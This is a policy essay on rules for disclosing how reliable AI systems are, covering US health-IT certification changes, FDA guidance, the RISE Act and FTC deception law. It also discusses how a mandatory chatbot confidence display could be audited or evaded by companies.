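American health-record software has had some of the most detailed AI disclosure requirements anywhere. The federal rule HTI-1 introduced them for federally certified software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Since January 2025, developers whose software includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users access to 31 facts about it. These include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs.

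On 26 October 2026, the government's health-technology office finalized a rule, HTI-5, that will end this requirement on 28 December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, while the proposal would have removed 34. The final version still includes the proposed cut to AI information.

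Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor AI tools, not clinicians treating patients. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist.

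Both sides may be right about who reads these documents. If clinicians don't open a separate page about a tool, chatbot users probably won't either, so where the information appears matters as much as whether a law requires it.

Even HTI-1 didn't require developers to show how reliable a particular prediction was. A sepsis tool might estimate a 30% risk for two patients, basing one estimate on thousands of similar patients in its training data and the other on a dozen. The doctor should probably trust the first estimate more, but the disclosures HTI-1 required only describe the tool as a whole.

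The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers give users clear information about the devices' performance and limitations. Software that only advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

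That condition applies to each recommendation, so it is more specific than a published average. But a tool can explain the basis for a recommendation without estimating confidence in it. For example, it can list the symptoms behind a diagnosis without indicating how often diagnoses based on those symptoms are wrong.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some civil liability if they disclose information about their products. Under the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), the immunity would cover AI errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and give professionals clear documentation of the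 product's known limitations and failure modes.

Immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it updated them late, it could lose its immunity for harm the delay caused. Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the disclosures would help professionals choose their tools, while leaving them responsible for the advice they give.

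The model specification could be especially revealing because the bill defines it to include the instructions given to human raters whose feedback helps train the product. If a company told its raters to mark down answers that say "I'm not sure", outsiders could find out. They could also see whether the hidden instructions in a chatbot's input discourage it from expressing doubt. The company could black out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each deletion in writing.

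The bill is weaker on calibration. A model card must include performance metrics and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a company doesn't have to publish how often its model's confidence is justified if no competitor does. The bill also doesn't cover people who use a chatbot without a professional, including most of those who ask about their own health or money.

PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

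### Could silence count as deception?

American consumer law might already bar companies from hiding a model's low confidence in an answer. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated leaving out an important fact as deceptive when this is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A company that knows an answer is probably wrong but presents it as fact arguably fits that description. The company would reply that every user sees a general warning that answers may be wrong.

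In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so confidence displays don't seem to be its main interest. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, alleging among other things that ChatGPT deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

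A settlement can create a disclosure duty, though an inquiry or lawsuit alone does not. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies required the company to explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised. Regulators could ask a chatbot company to agree to similar terms, including publishing how often its confident answers are wrong.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has also classified chatbot designs that work against users, known as dark patterns. Its taxonomy, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, is intended to help companies design better products. In *Chatbots in AI Search*, Smith (2026) starts from that report and warns that chatbots can sound certain when they are wrong, and that an answer that looks complete may stop people from reading further.

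Calling false certainty a dark pattern would make it easier to bring under consumer law, since regulators already pursue companies over designs that trick people into subscriptions. But companies usually design subscription traps deliberately, while much of a chatbot's certainty can arise unintentionally from training methods that reward guessing. A regulator would have a better case against a company that tested a working confidence display and dropped it to protect sales than against one whose chatbot only sounds sure.

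### Scholars' proposals

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021), Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues argued that transparency should include a model's uncertainty as well as explanations of its output. They reviewed ways to measure uncertainty, ways to communicate it to the people affected, and ways people misread it. Of these proposals, theirs comes closest to disclosure about individual answers, but it is a research agenda, not draft legislation.

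In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single such error may do too little damage for anyone to sue, but they argue that many small errors could gradually degrade what a society knows. They found that European law imposes only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth, and they proposed creating one for companies that provide language models.

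A duty of truth would apply to the model's content, while a display requirement would make companies show how confident the model is in that content. The two would work best together, because even a company that tried hard to make its model truthful would still have some errors to mark. Under a duty of truth, someone must also decide what is true, and Wachter and colleagues want this done through open, democratic processes. A confidence rule mostly avoids that problem for dates and doses, but not for contested subjects, where there is no agreed answer to test a confidence score against.

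### Checking a mandatory display

Suppose a law required every chatbot to show its confidence in factual claims. Somebody would have to check that the numbers were honest. To estimate the true success rate at a confidence level *p* to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about this many answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.03²

| Stated confidence | Answers to check |
|---|---|
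| 50% | About 1,070 |
| 70% | About 900 |
| 90% | About 380 |

That makes about 2,350 answers for one subject and 23,500 for ten. At $5 per check, the whole test would cost just under $120,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a regulator would have to repeat the test for every company, language and major new version. The regulator would also need new, secret questions, because a company could train its model on the old ones.

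Inspectors could check a random sample of real answers, which would reflect what people ask. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted insurance approvals shows what checking real cases can reveal. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned this because the agency kept records and an advocacy group sued to get them. With chatbots, inspectors would need to protect users' privacy, since many conversations are personal.

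A company could easily satisfy a calibration rule, even one with careful compliance checks, by printing its chatbot's average accuracy beside every answer. That figure would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

A rule that punished companies only for errors they hadn't marked as uncertain would push them to mark almost every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A careful company might mark 100 answers, including 35 of the errors, while a defensive one marks 900, including 49 of the errors. The defensive company would look better if the regulator counted only unmarked errors, but its users would have to check nine times as many answers, and most would soon stop. The regulator would therefore need to measure both the share of errors marked and the share of all answers marked.

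A company could also put the confidence display behind a menu, or train its chatbot to give vaguer answers with fewer checkable claims. "The bridge opened in the early 1930s" is less likely to be wrong than "1932", but it is also less useful. Lawmakers could write rules against each of these tactics, though a long list of detailed rules would be hard to apply to voice assistants, coding tools and products that don't exist yet.

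It is premature to require every chatbot to display its confidence until such a display has helped users in ordinary use over several weeks. A mandate would remove the disadvantage of being the first company to show doubt, because rivals would have to do the same. Supporters can also fairly argue that disclosure rules don't have to be perfect, since nutrition labels contain estimates and people misread them. But a nutrition label doesn't make food less nutritious, whereas some confidence displays have led people to accept more wrong answers.

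### Narrower rules

Lawmakers could start by requiring model owners to give paying business customers either the probability of each token in the visible answer or a confidence label for each sentence. Compliance would be simple to verify by checking whether the interface returns the data. A company that makes a legal-research tool could then test the probabilities or labels on its own questions and build a display around them.

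This rule would give rivals much less to copy than disclosing the 20 candidate tokens per step that some developers want. But token probabilities are less informative for models that reason before answering, so a company might comply by providing numbers that are nearly always close to 1. Confidence labels on sentences would be more useful if their accuracy were tested, but that would again raise the question of who tests them. Neither version would help people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

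The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. The EU could add calibration results to that documentation without regulating what those products show users.

Lawmakers could also require companies to publish calibration results by subject. The figures below are invented, with the same number of answers tested in each subject.

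| Subject | Confidence the system reports | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| General history | 90% | 91% |
| Medicine | 90% | 84% |
| Tax law | 90% | 71% |
| All three | 90% | 82% |

If a company published only the last row, readers wouldn't see that its scores are almost exactly right for history and badly wrong for tax law. With the full table, an accounting firm could avoid the product or insist on a correction, and journalists could compare companies. Artificial Analysis already tests models on factual questions about business, health and law, so outsiders could check at least some of the published results.

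Such a table would still give only averages. A parent might learn from it that a chatbot is unreliable on medicine, but not whether the dose on the screen is wrong. The rule would also not affect a company that computes no confidence scores, unless it required the company to publish its error rates by subject instead.

Lawmakers could follow the RISE Act's approach and offer limited protection from lawsuits to companies that publish calibration by subject and mark doubtful answers about health, law and money. To qualify, companies would need independent tests showing that the marks caught a reasonable share of errors without covering most answers. This would give them a reason to build a good detector of doubtful answers. If the law instead required companies to disclose every confidence score they compute, they might choose not to compute any.
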